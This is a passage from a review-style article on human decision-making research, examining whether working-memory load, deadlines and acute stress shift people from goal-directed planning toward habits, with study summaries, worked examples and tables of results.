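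Park and colleagues imposed the load by asking participants after each trial whether the image matched the one from two trials before. Among the 49 people they analyzed, accuracy on the main task fell from 80% to 72%.

| Correct response | Accuracy without load | Accuracy with load |
|---|---|---|
| Press to win | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Hold back to avoid a loss | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Hold back to win | 0.69 | 0.57 |
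| Press to avoid a loss | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The first two rows are the combinations that instinct favors. The size of the bias is the sum of their accuracies minus the sum of the other two, and it is 0.32 both with and without load. People differed a lot in how biased they were, though, so a modest change could have gone undetected.

In fitted models, a lower learning rate and more random choice accounted for the lower accuracy. Economides and colleagues found the same two changes. Although people learned more slowly under load, brain scans showed stronger prediction-error signals in their striatum and weaker connections between the striatum and two regions of the prefrontal cortex. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that working memory and reinforcement learning cooperate less when working memory is busy.

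### Pressing for something no longer wanted

None of these experiments includes a devaluation test, so they provide little evidence about habit in the strict sense. Habits are very hard to produce in the laboratory. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022) suspected that participants pay close attention to their goals, which hides whatever habits they have, and that loading working memory might reveal those habits.

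Participants first learned to press a button when a stimulus signaled a valuable outcome and not to press when it signaled a worthless one. The researchers then changed the value of some outcomes, which produced four kinds of trial.

| Outcome at test | Trained response | Correct response now |
|---|---|---|
| Still valuable | Press | Press |
| Devalued | Press | Hold back |
| Still worthless | Hold back | Hold back |
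| Newly valuable | Hold back | Press |

Half of the participants did the test with a working-memory load, which was absent during training. Both groups made some slips, responding as they had learned to even though the outcome had changed. The group under load made more, as van Timmeren and colleagues had predicted in a preregistered plan. The increase was specifically in presses for devalued outcomes.

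This complements the learning studies. Everyone learned under the same conditions before the load was applied, so load must have affected how people used what they had learned. It may have only weakened the control that usually holds the trained response in check, without strengthening the response itself.

Because the slips were concentrated among unwanted presses, they may not reflect habit. Holding back is also a trained response, and someone acting out of habit should keep holding back when an outcome becomes newly valuable. If load mainly increases the presses that people fail to stop, it may be interfering with their ability to inhibit an action more than with their pursuit of goals. A cached value would explain the slips equally well, since pressing for that stimulus had always been rewarded.

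### When load changes the balance

The most dependable effects of a second task are slower learning and noisier choice. They appear in tasks with and without planning, and Economides and colleagues found them in people who had practiced the main task for two days. These effects make choices worse, but not necessarily more habitual.

A second task shifts people away from planning only if they are reasoning with a model that is still new to them. Slips toward an unwanted outcome require a well-trained response, a recent change in the outcome's value, and a load that arrives between the two. The commuter who drives past the shop on a busy evening meets all three conditions. A newcomer to the town with the same errand and the same mental load has no usual route to follow and is more likely to take a wrong turn.

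## What does a deadline do to planning and habit?

A deadline limits how long a person can use working memory to make a choice, whereas a second task takes up some of that memory. The theories of arbitration predict that a short enough deadline will shift choices from planning toward cached values. Someone who has no time to plan three steps ahead may still have time to plan one, though most of these theories treat the matter as a choice between planning and cached values.

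### Planning part of the way

Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, set out plan-until-habit as an account of how people handle this. The chooser simulates the next k steps, adds up the rewards those steps should bring, and uses a cached value for everything after that:

value of an action = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) × rₖ₋₁ + γ^k × cached value of (s′, a′)

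Here r₀ is the reward expected at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The simulation stops at state s′, and a′ is the action the chooser would take there. If a step could lead to several states, the chooser averages over them.

Suppose γ is 0.9, k is 2, the two simulated steps bring rewards of 0 and 1, and the cached value at the stopping point is 2. The action's estimated value is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52. If the cached value is out of date and should be 1, this estimate is 0.81 too high. With ten simulated steps, the same error would add only 0.35, so deeper planning reduces the effect of an outdated cached value but takes longer.

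At k = 0 the formula reduces to the cached value, and the chooser is purely model-free. When k is large enough to reach the end of the problem, the cached value drops out and the chooser relies purely on planning. Designers of artificial planners cut off search at a fixed depth in this way, and Keramati and colleagues suggested that people do the same, choosing k according to the time and mental capacity they have.

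The ordinary two-step task cannot test this, because the first choice leaves only one step to simulate before the second-stage options, so a person plans either fully or not at all. Keramati and colleagues therefore added a stage.

### Two seconds against 700 milliseconds

Thirty London students took part. On each trial, a student chose between two images, each of which led 70% of the time to one of two second-stage states and 30% of the time to the other. The student then chose again, and a second common or rare transition led to one of four final states, only one of which held a point. The point stayed in place for about five trials and then moved, so a student who had just found it had good reason to go back to that state.

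Suppose a student picks left, arrives by a common transition at state A, and then reaches the point by a rare transition. The final state with the point is easier to reach from state B, where right usually leads. From B the chance of reaching it is 0.7, and from A it is 0.3. A full planner calculates

left = 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

right = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58

and switches to right. A student with k = 1 looks only as far as A and B and then uses the cached values of the options there. Winning has just raised the value of the option chosen at A. If the best cached value is now 0.6 at A and 0.2 at B, left is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48 and right is worth 0.32, so this student picks left again. The other kinds of winning trial separate the remaining cases.

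| Transitions on the last winning trial | Full planning (k = 2) | Plan-until-habit (k = 1) | Cached values only (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, then rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, then common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, then rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Fifteen students had 2 seconds for each response and the other fifteen had 700 milliseconds. The hurried group showed a weaker pattern of full planning after both wins and losses. It showed a stronger k = 1 pattern after wins, but the groups did not differ after losses. In both groups, the model that best explained first-stage choices combined full planning with plan-until-habit and had no purely model-free component, so even the hurried students looked at least one step ahead.

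At the second stage only one step remained, so a student could either plan it or use cached values. The weight on cached values was 0.59 in the hurried group and 0.37 in the other group. Within each group, students who relied more on plan-until-habit at the first stage also relied more on cached values at the second.

People might instead plan only a step or two ahead and ignore whatever lies beyond. Keramati and colleagues could rule this out for their task. The first stage never gave a reward, so a student who looked only one step ahead would have valued both images at zero and chosen between them at random. The students did not choose at random, so they must have used some stored estimate of the value of later steps.

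This is better evidence for a shift toward cached values than the experiments with a second task, in which planning weakened while the influence of cached values stayed the same or faded. Here, the cached values of the second-stage options influenced hurried students more than unhurried ones, at least after wins.

Fifteen people per group is very few. The second-stage weights varied by 0.18 and 0.23 around their averages. If those are standard deviations across students, the real difference between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.37. Keramati and colleagues also fitted each group separately, with a method that pulls individual estimates toward the group's average, which can make two groups look more distinct than they are. The hurried group also had more practice than the other, with 500 trials against 350, so time pressure was not the only difference between them.

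### An old response that comes out too early

A deadline can also lead people to give a wrong answer they have already prepared. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues that became the model for most later work on this. People learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols, and practiced for 4,000 trials over four days. Hardwick and colleagues then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, people learned the new arrangement about as quickly as they did after minimal practice, and seemed to have formed no habit.

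The test that followed controlled how long people had to prepare. They heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared at an unpredictable moment up to 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds to prepare, people could only guess. With roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds, those who had practiced for four days often pressed the old key for a swapped symbol. With more time, they mostly pressed the new one. After minimal practice, the old key had no such advantage at any preparation time.

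Hardwick and colleagues explained the result with a model in which seeing the symbol makes the old response ready first. The correct response takes longer, and when it is ready it replaces the old one. A person who has to act in between produces whichever response is ready at that moment. Leaving out guesses and lapses,

chance of the old response at time t = chance that the habit is ready by t × chance that the correct response is not

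Suppose, using made-up figures, that the habit is ready after 350 milliseconds on average (standard deviation 50) and the correct response after 500 (standard deviation 100). The chance of the habitual response is then about 16% at 300 milliseconds, 71% at 400, 50% at 500 and 16% at 600.

If further practice makes the habit ready 50 milliseconds sooner and changes nothing else, the chance at 400 milliseconds rises from 71% to 82%. Hardwick and colleagues found something like this in 14 people who practiced for 20 days. The participants pressed the old key more often under short deadlines, and faster preparation of the old response was enough to explain the increase. They also made more slips while learning the new arrangement with no deadline, apparently because they kept answering at the quick pace they had practiced.

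In this model, unhurried people also prepare the habitual response, but they correct it before it shows in their behavior. That would help explain why long training has so often failed to produce habits in human experiments, since those tests usually gave people plenty of time. Several laboratories have replicated the basic result, and *Accelerating Habits* (Sosliuk, Bodnar and colleagues, 2026), a seven-day online study of 60 people, again found more habitual responding under time limits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to a related finding by Luque and colleagues that people slowed down when a correct response went against their training. The slowing grew with practice but appeared only under time pressure.

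The remapping test, in which the keys are swapped, provides little evidence about planning because participants don't have to work out where an action leads or how much the result is worth. The correct response follows a newly learned rule about which key goes with which symbol, and this rule competes with an old one of the same kind.

### When the correct response is to do nothing

If a short deadline exposes habits that people normally hide, it should also do so in a devaluation test. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* by giving two groups the same training and then different tests.

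Participants guided a character named Sam, who liked meeting people and being in nature. Four organizations, shown as colored buildings, each offered one of these, and Sam had to contact each by phone or by bicycle. Participants trained for six sessions and 1,440 trials, earning points for choosing the right method. In the devaluation test, 29 people learned that Sam was now bored with one of the two outcomes and that they should not respond to the organizations offering it. In the remapping test, 28 people learned that two organizations had switched between phone and bicycle. Both groups had to respond on the last of three tones, with between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

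The two slip columns below give the change in habitual responses relative to the shortest preparation time, in percentage points. The index columns give a measure that corrects for how readily people responded when the habit was still appropriate.

| Time to prepare | Slips, remapping | Slips, devaluation | Habit index, remapping | Habit index, devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 s | baseline | baseline | 0.50 | 0.38 |
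| 0.5–0.8 s | −19 | +4 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.8–1.1 s | −27 | +7 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 1.1–1.4 s | −28 | +6 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

In the remapping test, people made the most slips when they had the least time, as expected. In the devaluation test, people made slightly more slips when they had longer to think. Most of this increase disappeared without the two participants who had done the opposite of what the instructions asked, though a small increase remained at 0.8 to 1.1 seconds.

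The preprint of *Does Time Pressure Reveal Habits?* suggests that a bias toward withholding responses had hidden the habits at first. The correct response to an unwanted outcome is to do nothing, so people who do nothing because they haven't had time to prepare a response appear to be showing self-control. At the shortest preparation times, participants failed to respond on about 21% of trials where they should have responded, compared with about 16% at the longest.

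The habit index is meant to remove that credit. For devaluation, it is 1 − (share of presses for wanted outcomes − share of presses for unwanted ones). Suppose a hurried person presses on 70% of wanted trials and 10% of unwanted ones, which gives an index of 0.40. With more time, the same person presses on 85% and 15%. Slips have increased, but the index has fallen to 0.30 because the person now distinguishes better between wanted and unwanted outcomes. In the data, the index fell with more time in both tests, but by much less for devaluation than for remapping.

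The index has its own weakness, because it also rises when people hesitate. Someone who presses on half of the wanted trials and never on the unwanted ones scores 0.50 without making any habitual responses. Some slips may also have come from forgetting. Before the test, participants matched organizations to outcomes correctly 79% of the time, down from 93% on the first day, and those who remembered less discriminated less between wanted and unwanted outcomes. Participants got feedback on their errors before the test began, but they probably didn't remember all of it.

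A devaluation test in which doing nothing counts as correct is a poor way to measure what people do in a hurry, so these data do not show that time pressure suppresses habit. Rafei and colleagues describe a study by Du and Haith that supports this reading. After one day of training, people showed much stronger signs of habit when they had to switch to a different response than when they had to withhold one. In another study they describe, by Hennessy and colleagues, people made habitual errors only for outcomes that had gained value, where the error is a failure to press. Van Timmeren and colleagues found the reverse when they loaded working memory, as the extra errors were presses that people should have held back. These studies come from different laboratories and used different tasks, but the comparison fits the idea that a deadline makes people miss responses while a distraction makes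 responses harder to stop.

Hurried people may also rely on responses that need no training. Sharma and Seger (2026) report in *Time Pressure Increases Reliance on Pavlovian Bias during Decision-Making* that 98 people showed more Pavlovian bias when they had less time. Park and colleagues found no change in this bias under working-memory load. Sharma and Seger's result is so far only a conference abstract, but if it holds up, time pressure and working-memory load also differ in their effects on Pavlovian bias.

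### Learned sequences at 600 milliseconds

Researchers in Dresden have studied habits that people carry out as sequences, such as the turns on a familiar drive. Frölich and colleagues gave 100 people 600 milliseconds to press the key that matched a target appearing in one of four boxes. In some blocks the targets repeated a hidden sequence of 12 positions, and in others the order was random. Over two days people became faster and more accurate in the repeating blocks, which shows that they had learned the sequence.

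On about 15% of trials two targets appeared at once, and the participant could choose between them. Two of the boxes gave a point 80% of the time and the other two 20% of the time, and participants knew which were better. On the second day, they chose the better box on 84.0% of random trials where the two boxes had different odds. This rose to 90.7% when the sequence led to the better box and fell to 68.1% when it led to the worse one, so in the latter case they picked the worse box about twice as often as on random trials. The more a person had sped up by learning the sequence, the more it affected their choices, with a correlation of 0.58 on the second day, according to Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Corrigendum*.

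Repetition explains these errors better than cached values for the four boxes, which would always favor the 80% box. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, repeated the experiment with 60 people and fitted models in which a habit strengthens each time the same key follows the same two keys, regardless of reward. Those models did better than models based on reward alone.

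Wagner and colleagues also found substantial evidence that, for 30 of the 60 people, the habit's influence weakened when the sequence conflicted with the better choice. For 7 people the evidence favored a constant influence, and for the rest it was unclear. They then modeled each choice as a process that starts somewhere between two options and gathers evidence until it reaches one of them. When the sequence and the goal agreed, people started closer to the better option. When they conflicted, the starting point hardly moved, but evidence for the better option built up more slowly. Even within 600 milliseconds, people can apparently use a habit when it helps and partly restrain it when it doesn't.

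Neither Dresden study compared the 600-millisecond limit with a longer one, so they show how habits and goals interact under a deadline but not what the deadline itself does. Near the end of the first study, the task sped up for half of the participants because feedback stayed on the screen for 250 milliseconds instead of 400. This shortened the pause between trials but not the 600 milliseconds for responding, and it had no significant effect on their choices.

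### Planning less or getting caught early

A person with a deadline may plan fewer steps and use cached values for the rest, as the students in the three-stage task seem to have done. The deadline then changes how the person reaches an answer, but the cached values still reflect past rewards. In remapping, the person is still preparing the correct response when the deadline forces them to act, so they give a practiced response instead. That response need not have any value attached to it, and it would have been ready even without the deadline.

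The experiments do not separate these two effects as cleanly as their explanations do. Keramati and colleagues used only two time limits, so instead of choosing a shallower plan, the hurried students may have started to plan all the way, reached a one-step answer first, and run out of time. Forcing responses at many moments, as Hardwick and colleagues did with their tones, would show whether the patterns for k = 0, 1 and 2 appear one after another in the three-stage task. Another test would occasionally give hurried students two seconds without warning. Students who had settled on a shallow plan should choose as before, while those whose planning the deadline had interrupted should improve.

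The difference matters for longer deadlines. In remapping, the correct response had mostly replaced the old one within a second, although people still made a few slips at that point. A manager who gets ten minutes for a decision that should take a day has ample time to discard a first reaction, but may not have time to work through every consequence and may fill in the rest with estimates from earlier decisions. Even the longer time limit in the three-stage task was only two seconds per choice, so extending plan-until-habit to minutes is a guess, though the reasoning behind it does not depend on the length of the deadline.

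## Does acute stress make people act from habit?

Acute stress can affect people's choices even when they have plenty of time and no second task. Researchers usually induce it with a short stressor, such as ice water or a speech in front of unfriendly judges, and measure the stress hormone cortisol in saliva to check that it worked. Cortisol peaks about 25 minutes after the stressor begins, so many researchers wait about that long before testing participants. Early experiments suggested that a few minutes of stress made people keep working for food they no longer wanted. Later researchers have mostly failed to find this effect in stressed people as a whole, though some have found it in people whose cortisol rose sharply or whose working memory was poor.

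### Chocolate milk and ice water

In 2009, Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf reported that people who were under stress while they learned a task kept choosing the action that had earned them a food, even after eating their fill of it. The stress came before both the learning and the test, so it could have disrupted either. In *Socially evaluated cold pressor stress after instrumental learning favors habits* (2010), they therefore applied the stressor after the learning.

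The researchers recruited 68 students but left out 17 who disliked at least one of the foods. On each trial, a student clicked one of two symbols on a screen, and a tube then delivered a sip of a drink or nothing. On chocolate trials, the better symbol brought chocolate milk 50% of the time and peppermint tea 20% of the time, while the other symbol brought only tea, 20% of the time. Orange trials worked the same way with orange juice, and a third kind delivered only water. The students did 75 trials of each kind and came to prefer the symbols that brought chocolate milk and orange juice.

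They then ate either chocolate pudding or oranges until they wanted no more. Afterward, the students rated the matching drink much lower than before, but rated the other drink about the same. Then 28 students held a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while an unfriendly experimenter watched and filmed them. The other 23 held a hand in warm water with nobody watching. On a stress scale from 0 to 100, the ice-water group rated the experience 46 and the warm-water group rated it 6.

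The test began 25 minutes later and delivered no chocolate milk or orange juice. In the first 15 trials of each kind, unstressed students still chose the symbol for the drink they wanted, but no longer preferred the symbol for the drink they had tired of. Stressed students chose both symbols about as often as they had at the end of training. The effect size was 0.23 on the scale Schwabe and Wolf used, where 0.12 counts as large.

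The pattern is hard to explain as noisier choice. If stress had only made the students more erratic, they would also have clicked less often on the symbol for the drink they still wanted. But the experiment doesn't show whether stress weakened their use of goals or strengthened the trained response, because either would keep them clicking for the drink they no longer wanted. Schwabe and Wolf think stress more likely weakened control, especially over unwanted responses, because the prefrontal cortex has many cortisol receptors. They acknowledge that the stressor may have distracted people. In that case, stress would work much like a second task, and the result would resemble the extra slips that van Timmeren and colleagues found when they loaded people's working memory.

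After the first 15 trials, the stressed students stopped favoring the unwanted drink's symbol, and everyone began choosing at random. This quick change fits out-of-date cached values better than strict habits, although the students may also have worked out that the drinks had stopped coming.

The effect was more persistent in the 2009 study, where stressed people still favored the unwanted option after 45 test trials. They also remembered less about which action earned which food, and more of them failed to learn the task at all. Stress before learning may therefore leave people without the knowledge they need to plan. In the 2010 study, stressed students remembered these links as well as the others did but used them less.

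### Each person's cortisol as the predictor

Among the stressed students in the 2010 study, those whose cortisol rose more chose the unwanted drink's symbol more often. The correlation was 0.57, so differences in cortisol accounted for about a third of the variation in those choices. Several later researchers also looked at each person's cortisol rise instead of only comparing stressed and unstressed people.

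In a 2013 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Otto and colleagues exposed people to ice water for three minutes and had them complete 200 trials of a two-step task. People whose cortisol rose more planned less, but their use of cached values did not change, so stress seems to have weakened planning without strengthening habit. The drop in planning occurred mainly in people with low working-memory capacity.

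Tom Smeets and colleagues ran two studies with devaluation tests for *Stress-induced reliance on habitual behavior is moderated by cortisol reactivity* (2019). In the second, they trained people for longer, to build stronger habits, and had them eat until they were full. Neither study found that stressed people as a group acted more from habit than unstressed people. In both, however, stressed people whose cortisol rose acted more from habit than both unstressed people and stressed people whose cortisol did not rise.

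Evidence of this kind is limited because experimenters can randomly assign people to ice water but not to a cortisol response. People who react strongly to a stressor may differ from others in ways that also affect how much they plan. *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Radenbach and colleagues that tested the same people after a stressor and after a harmless control procedure. Those whose cortisol rose more in response to the stressor showed a different balance between planning and cached values in both sessions. Cortisol reactivity may therefore partly reflect how a person generally makes choices. Drug studies can avoid this problem by raising cortisol directly.

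In the same experiment, acute stress affected the balance only in combination with chronic (long-term) stress. Zwosta and colleagues looked for this pattern in their own data and did not find it.

### Does a good working memory protect people?

If stress mainly interferes with working memory, people with more working-memory capacity should be able to lose some and still plan. Otto and colleagues' result fits this idea, as does a 2019 study by Quaedflieg and colleagues. In that study, which used another devaluation task, people responded more habitually after stress only if they had low working-memory capacity.

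*Stress reduces both model-based and model-free neural computations during flexible learning* (Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues, 2021) compared how stress affected people with high and low memory scores in a two-step task. In the memory test, taken before the stressor, participants had to say whether each digit matched the one shown two or three places earlier. Cremer and colleagues measured how much participants' choices changed when the odds of reward reversed. Stressed people with low scores differed clearly from the unstressed group (p = 0.0065), but stressed people with high scores did not (p = 0.28).

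This study doesn't add much support for the idea that a good working memory protects people from the effects of stress, though the idea remains plausible because two other teams found such protection. A test of whether stress affected the high and low scorers differently gave a p-value of 0.35. Cremer and colleagues report that this interaction was not significant and treat the subgroup pattern cautiously. A clear effect in one subgroup and an unclear effect in the other can easily arise when the true effect is the same in both, especially with only 10 to 19 people in each.

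### Less planning, or noisier choices?

For their main result, Cremer and colleagues tested 58 people, half of whom went through the Trier Social Stress Test. In this widely used procedure, people give a mock job application speech and then do mental arithmetic in front of a panel that gives no encouragement. Everyone then did 202 trials of a two-step task in a brain scanner. The researchers reversed some of the odds of reward six times without warning, rather than letting them drift, so participants had to notice each change and adjust.

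In the fitted model, the average weight on planning was 0.38 in the unstressed group and 0.37 in the stressed group. Stressed participants did not clearly earn more or less than unstressed ones. They chose somewhat more randomly at the first stage, but the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.056).

If the extra randomness was real, planning and cached values both lost influence, as they did when Economides and colleagues gave practiced participants a second task.

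Cremer and colleagues also found that stressed people's first-stage choices changed less around a reversal, which they describe as reduced sensitivity to change. However, the groups did not differ clearly in the four trials after a reversal. The difference arose in the four trials before it, when stressed people chose the better option less often, which left less room for that rate to fall when the odds reversed. Noisier choice explains this at least as well as slow adjustment does.

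The title's claim that stress reduced both kinds of computation comes from the brain scans. In stressed people, one region of the prefrontal cortex responded less to model-free prediction errors, and the back of the hippocampus responded less to model-based ones. But the same prefrontal region responded more to model-based errors, so the scans do not show a uniform loss. People's behavior gives only weak evidence that stress reduced either kind of computation.

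The researchers suggest that the reversals made the task harder and pushed everyone toward cached values, so there was little planning left for stress to reduce. That may be true, but the average weight on planning was close to the median of 0.39 that Daw and colleagues found in the original task. The size of the study is a more obvious limit. Cremer and colleagues planned it to detect an effect of 0.7 standard deviations, because earlier experiments in their laboratory had found effects that large, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

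Zwosta and colleagues summarize a 2017 study by Park and colleagues in which stress strengthened model-free behavior in a two-step task, but only after trials where a possible reward did not appear. Of three teams using versions of this task, one found less planning under stress, one found more reliance on cached values after missed rewards, and one found no change in the balance between planning and cached values. If stress had one strong effect on planning, these results should agree more closely.

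### Reading goals and responses from brain activity

A devaluation test shows only which action a person chooses, so it cannot separate a weaker goal from a stronger habit. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* used EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, to try to tell the two apart.

Their 58 participants played space traders. On each trial, they saw one of two patterned cards and chose whether to offer it to a red or a blue alien tribe. The right tribe gave back a picture of either an object or a scene, and one kind of picture was worth more points than the other. Each accepted trade also cost points. At the beginning, middle and end of the task, the experimenters made one kind of picture worthless, so trading for it only lost points. They hid the points during these blocks so that participants could not learn from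 the losses and had to use what they already knew.

Before and after the game, participants did a separate memory task with the same kinds of pictures and alien symbols. The researchers trained a program on brain recordings from that task to recognize whether someone had an object or a scene in mind, and a red or a blue alien. The program was right 66% of the time for the pictures and 72% for the aliens, against 50% for guessing. They then applied it to recordings from the trading game. A trace of the picture before the choice suggests that the person is thinking about the outcome, while a trace of the alien suggests that the card has already triggered a response.

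Participants who had gone through the Trier Social Stress Test just before the game behaved like the others in the first two devaluation periods, but traded more often for the worthless picture in the last. This happened only when the more valuable picture had lost its worth, and the difference was about 0.7 standard deviations. The participants avoided the worthless picture when they could pick a picture directly at no cost, so they had not forgotten which one it was.

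In stressed people, traces of the outcome had weakened by the end of the game and traces of the response had strengthened. People whose outcome traces weakened more made more of the unwanted trades (a correlation of about 0.48), as did people whose response traces strengthened more (0.32). The two changes were unrelated. The researchers conclude that stress both weakens goal-directed processing and strengthens habitual processing.

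This is the most direct evidence that stress strengthens trained responses, but it is not conclusive. The researchers acknowledge that a goal-directed person also has to call up a response, so a stronger trace of the alien need not mean a stronger habit. The analysis of outcome traces also includes only 41 of the 58 participants.

The timing is also odd. Stressed people's cortisol was high when the game began and returned to normal before it ended, but the difference in behavior appeared only at the end. The researchers point out that cortisol can have slower effects that outlast the rise, and that the effects of stress early in learning might appear only after a lot of practice. Either explanation could be right, but both make the result harder to compare with Schwabe and Wolf's, who found their effect near the hormone's peak.

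### When unstressed people fail the test

In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) repeated both of Schwabe and Wolf's experiments as closely as they could. The stressor came before learning in one experiment and after it in the other. The team preregistered both studies, committing to their methods and analyses in advance.

*Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* reports that participants learned the task, that the stressor raised their cortisol and their reported stress, and that eating one of the foods reduced their desire for it. But in the test, neither stressed nor unstressed participants distinguished between the food they still wanted and the one they did not. Because the unstressed participants had not acted on their goals, there was no goal-directed behavior for stress to remove.

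An experiment cannot show whether stress makes people act from habit if unstressed people already look habitual. Suppose, as a made-up example, that unstressed people choose the symbol for an unwanted food on 25% of trials. If stressed people choose it on 70%, stress has shifted them toward habit. If they also choose it on 25%, this is a null result, which counts against the hypothesis. But if both groups choose it on 70%, stress may have no effect or a large one that the experiment could not detect, so the hypothesis remains untested.

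The failure also does not show that the unstressed participants were acting from habit. Smeets and colleagues suggest that eating one food may have made the other less appealing too. A person who has had enough of both has no reason to prefer either symbol, so planning and habit would be hard to tell apart. In the 2010 study, by contrast, the students had mostly lost interest only in the food they had eaten. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues make a related argument about weak devaluation in habit tests generally.

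The failed replications therefore leave open whether stress promotes habit, but they weaken the original evidence that it does. That evidence depended on about two dozen unstressed students in the 2010 study adjusting their choices to what they wanted. In two careful attempts with the same procedure, unstressed people did not adjust. Either the procedure works only under conditions nobody has identified, or the behavior of the original control groups was partly due to chance.

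Buabang and colleagues devalued the food through taste aversion, which makes it unpleasant, rather than through fullness. They did not reproduce the original pattern either.

### A null result with habits that did form

Zwosta and colleagues avoided the problem by using a task that reliably shows habits in unstressed people. They recruited 152 people and analyzed 129. Most of those they excluded had not learned the task well enough. In one experiment, 64 people went through either the Trier Social Stress Test or a version without judges. In the other, 65 people either kept a foot in ice-cold water while doing mental arithmetic on camera or kept it in lukewarm water while doing an easy counting task.

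Before the stressor, participants learned how to turn the screen blue or orange. For natural objects such as a tree or a cow, one key produced blue and the other orange, and for artificial objects such as a car the keys were reversed. After the stressor, they completed 784 trials in which each picture had one correct key, whatever its category. For half of the pictures, the correct key earned points worth money, and for the other half it prevented a loss of points.

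Participants then stopped earning points and had to produce the color that a frame around the picture indicated. Sometimes this required the key they had practiced for that picture and sometimes the other one. On some trials they could press either key.

People made more errors and responded more slowly when the color they needed required the unpracticed key. When they had a free choice, they pressed the right-hand key 70% of the time for pictures trained with that key and 64% for pictures trained with the left. Stress did not change any of these effects of practice, whether people had trained to win points or to avoid losing them. The stressed group responded more slowly overall, but it had already been slower before the stressor, so stress probably did not cause the difference.

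Zwosta and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about five times as likely if stress had no effect on habit strength as if it had one, which is moderate support for no effect. Someone who had thought the two equally plausible should now put the chance of no effect at about 83%. Unstressed people did show habits, so the null result was not due to a lack of habits for stress to strengthen.

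The researchers also tested whether the effect depended on a rise in cortisol, an explanation used to defend earlier findings. The results were the same when they compared only the 51 stressed people whose cortisol had risen substantially with the 58 unstressed people whose cortisol had not. Across all participants, the size of the cortisol rise was unrelated to how strongly habit interfered, with a correlation of 0.03 for errors.

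Zwosta and colleagues could still have missed a modest effect. They calculate an 89% chance of detecting a small effect on errors, but "small" here is relative to how much people's overall error rates vary. Relative to how much the strength of people's habits varies, the same effect is a little over half a standard deviation. Schwabe and Wolf's 2010 result is about twice that large, so Zwosta and colleagues would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size.

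The task also differs from a devaluation test, in which people have to give up something they no longer want. Here, participants had to follow a rule from earlier in the session despite interference from a practiced response, and they had up to two seconds to answer. Stress might still make people slower to notice that an old reward has lost its appeal. But if it strengthened habits in general, Zwosta and colleagues should have seen that effect, particularly since people practiced for so long after the stressor.

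The evidence suggests that acute stress sometimes reduces planning or makes choices less consistent, but does not reliably make people act from habit. Testing the more specific claims about cortisol and working memory requires experiments large enough to show whether stress affects people differently depending on their cortisol response or working memory capacity. In the table, "either" marks results that weaker planning or a stronger trained response could explain equally well.

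| Study, sample and stressor | Task | Result | Effect of scarcity it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwabe and Wolf, 2009; stress before learning | Devaluation by satiety | Stressed people kept choosing the unwanted food | Either |
| Schwabe and Wolf, 2010; 51 students; ice water after learning | Devaluation by satiety | Same, for the first 15 test trials of each kind | Either |
| Otto and colleagues, 2013; ice water | Two-step task | Less planning as cortisol rose, mainly with low working memory | Planning weakens, cache unchanged |
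| Park and colleagues, 2017 | Two-step task | More model-free choice after missed rewards | Cache gains strength |
| *Stress-induced reliance on habitual behavior is moderated by cortisol reactivity*; two studies | Devaluation | No overall effect; more habit in people whose cortisol rose | Either, in that subgroup |
| Quaedflieg and colleagues, 2019 | Devaluation | More habit only with low working memory | Either, in that subgroup |
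| Cremer and colleagues; 58 people; judged speech and arithmetic | Two-step task with reversals | Same balance, slightly noisier first choices | Both weaken, weakly supported |
| *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning*; 58 people; judged speech and arithmetic | Repeated devaluation with EEG | More unwanted trades late in training; weaker outcome and stronger response traces | Planning weakens and trained response strengthens |
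| Smeets and colleagues, 2023; two replications; stress before or after learning | Devaluation by satiety | Neither group acted on the devaluation | Cannot tell |
| Buabang and colleagues | Devaluation by taste aversion | Original pattern did not appear | None shown |
| Zwosta and colleagues; 129 people; judged speech or ice water, each with arithmetic | Practiced key against required key | Clear habits, unchanged by stress | None |

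## Can laboratory tests tell a habit from a goal in people?

Most of the stress experiments inferred habit from people's failure to adjust in a devaluation test, but people can fail to adjust for other reasons. In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that a participant may be confused, may not have learned which action earns which reward, or may be trying things out after noticing that the rewards have stopped. A participant may also still want the reward, or may have lost interest in every reward on offer.

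Suppose stress makes 10 people in 100 forget which button earns which food, without changing their habits. Those ten will press both buttons equally often, and the researchers will count ten more people as acting from habit.

Researchers also infer a habit in these tests when they find no reliable difference between responses for wanted and unwanted rewards, and small experiments often miss differences that exist. The result can also depend on how much of the test they analyze. No rewards arrive during the test, so people gradually stop responding for either reward and the difference shrinks. Their behavior may therefore look goal-directed in the first minute but habitual over the whole test.

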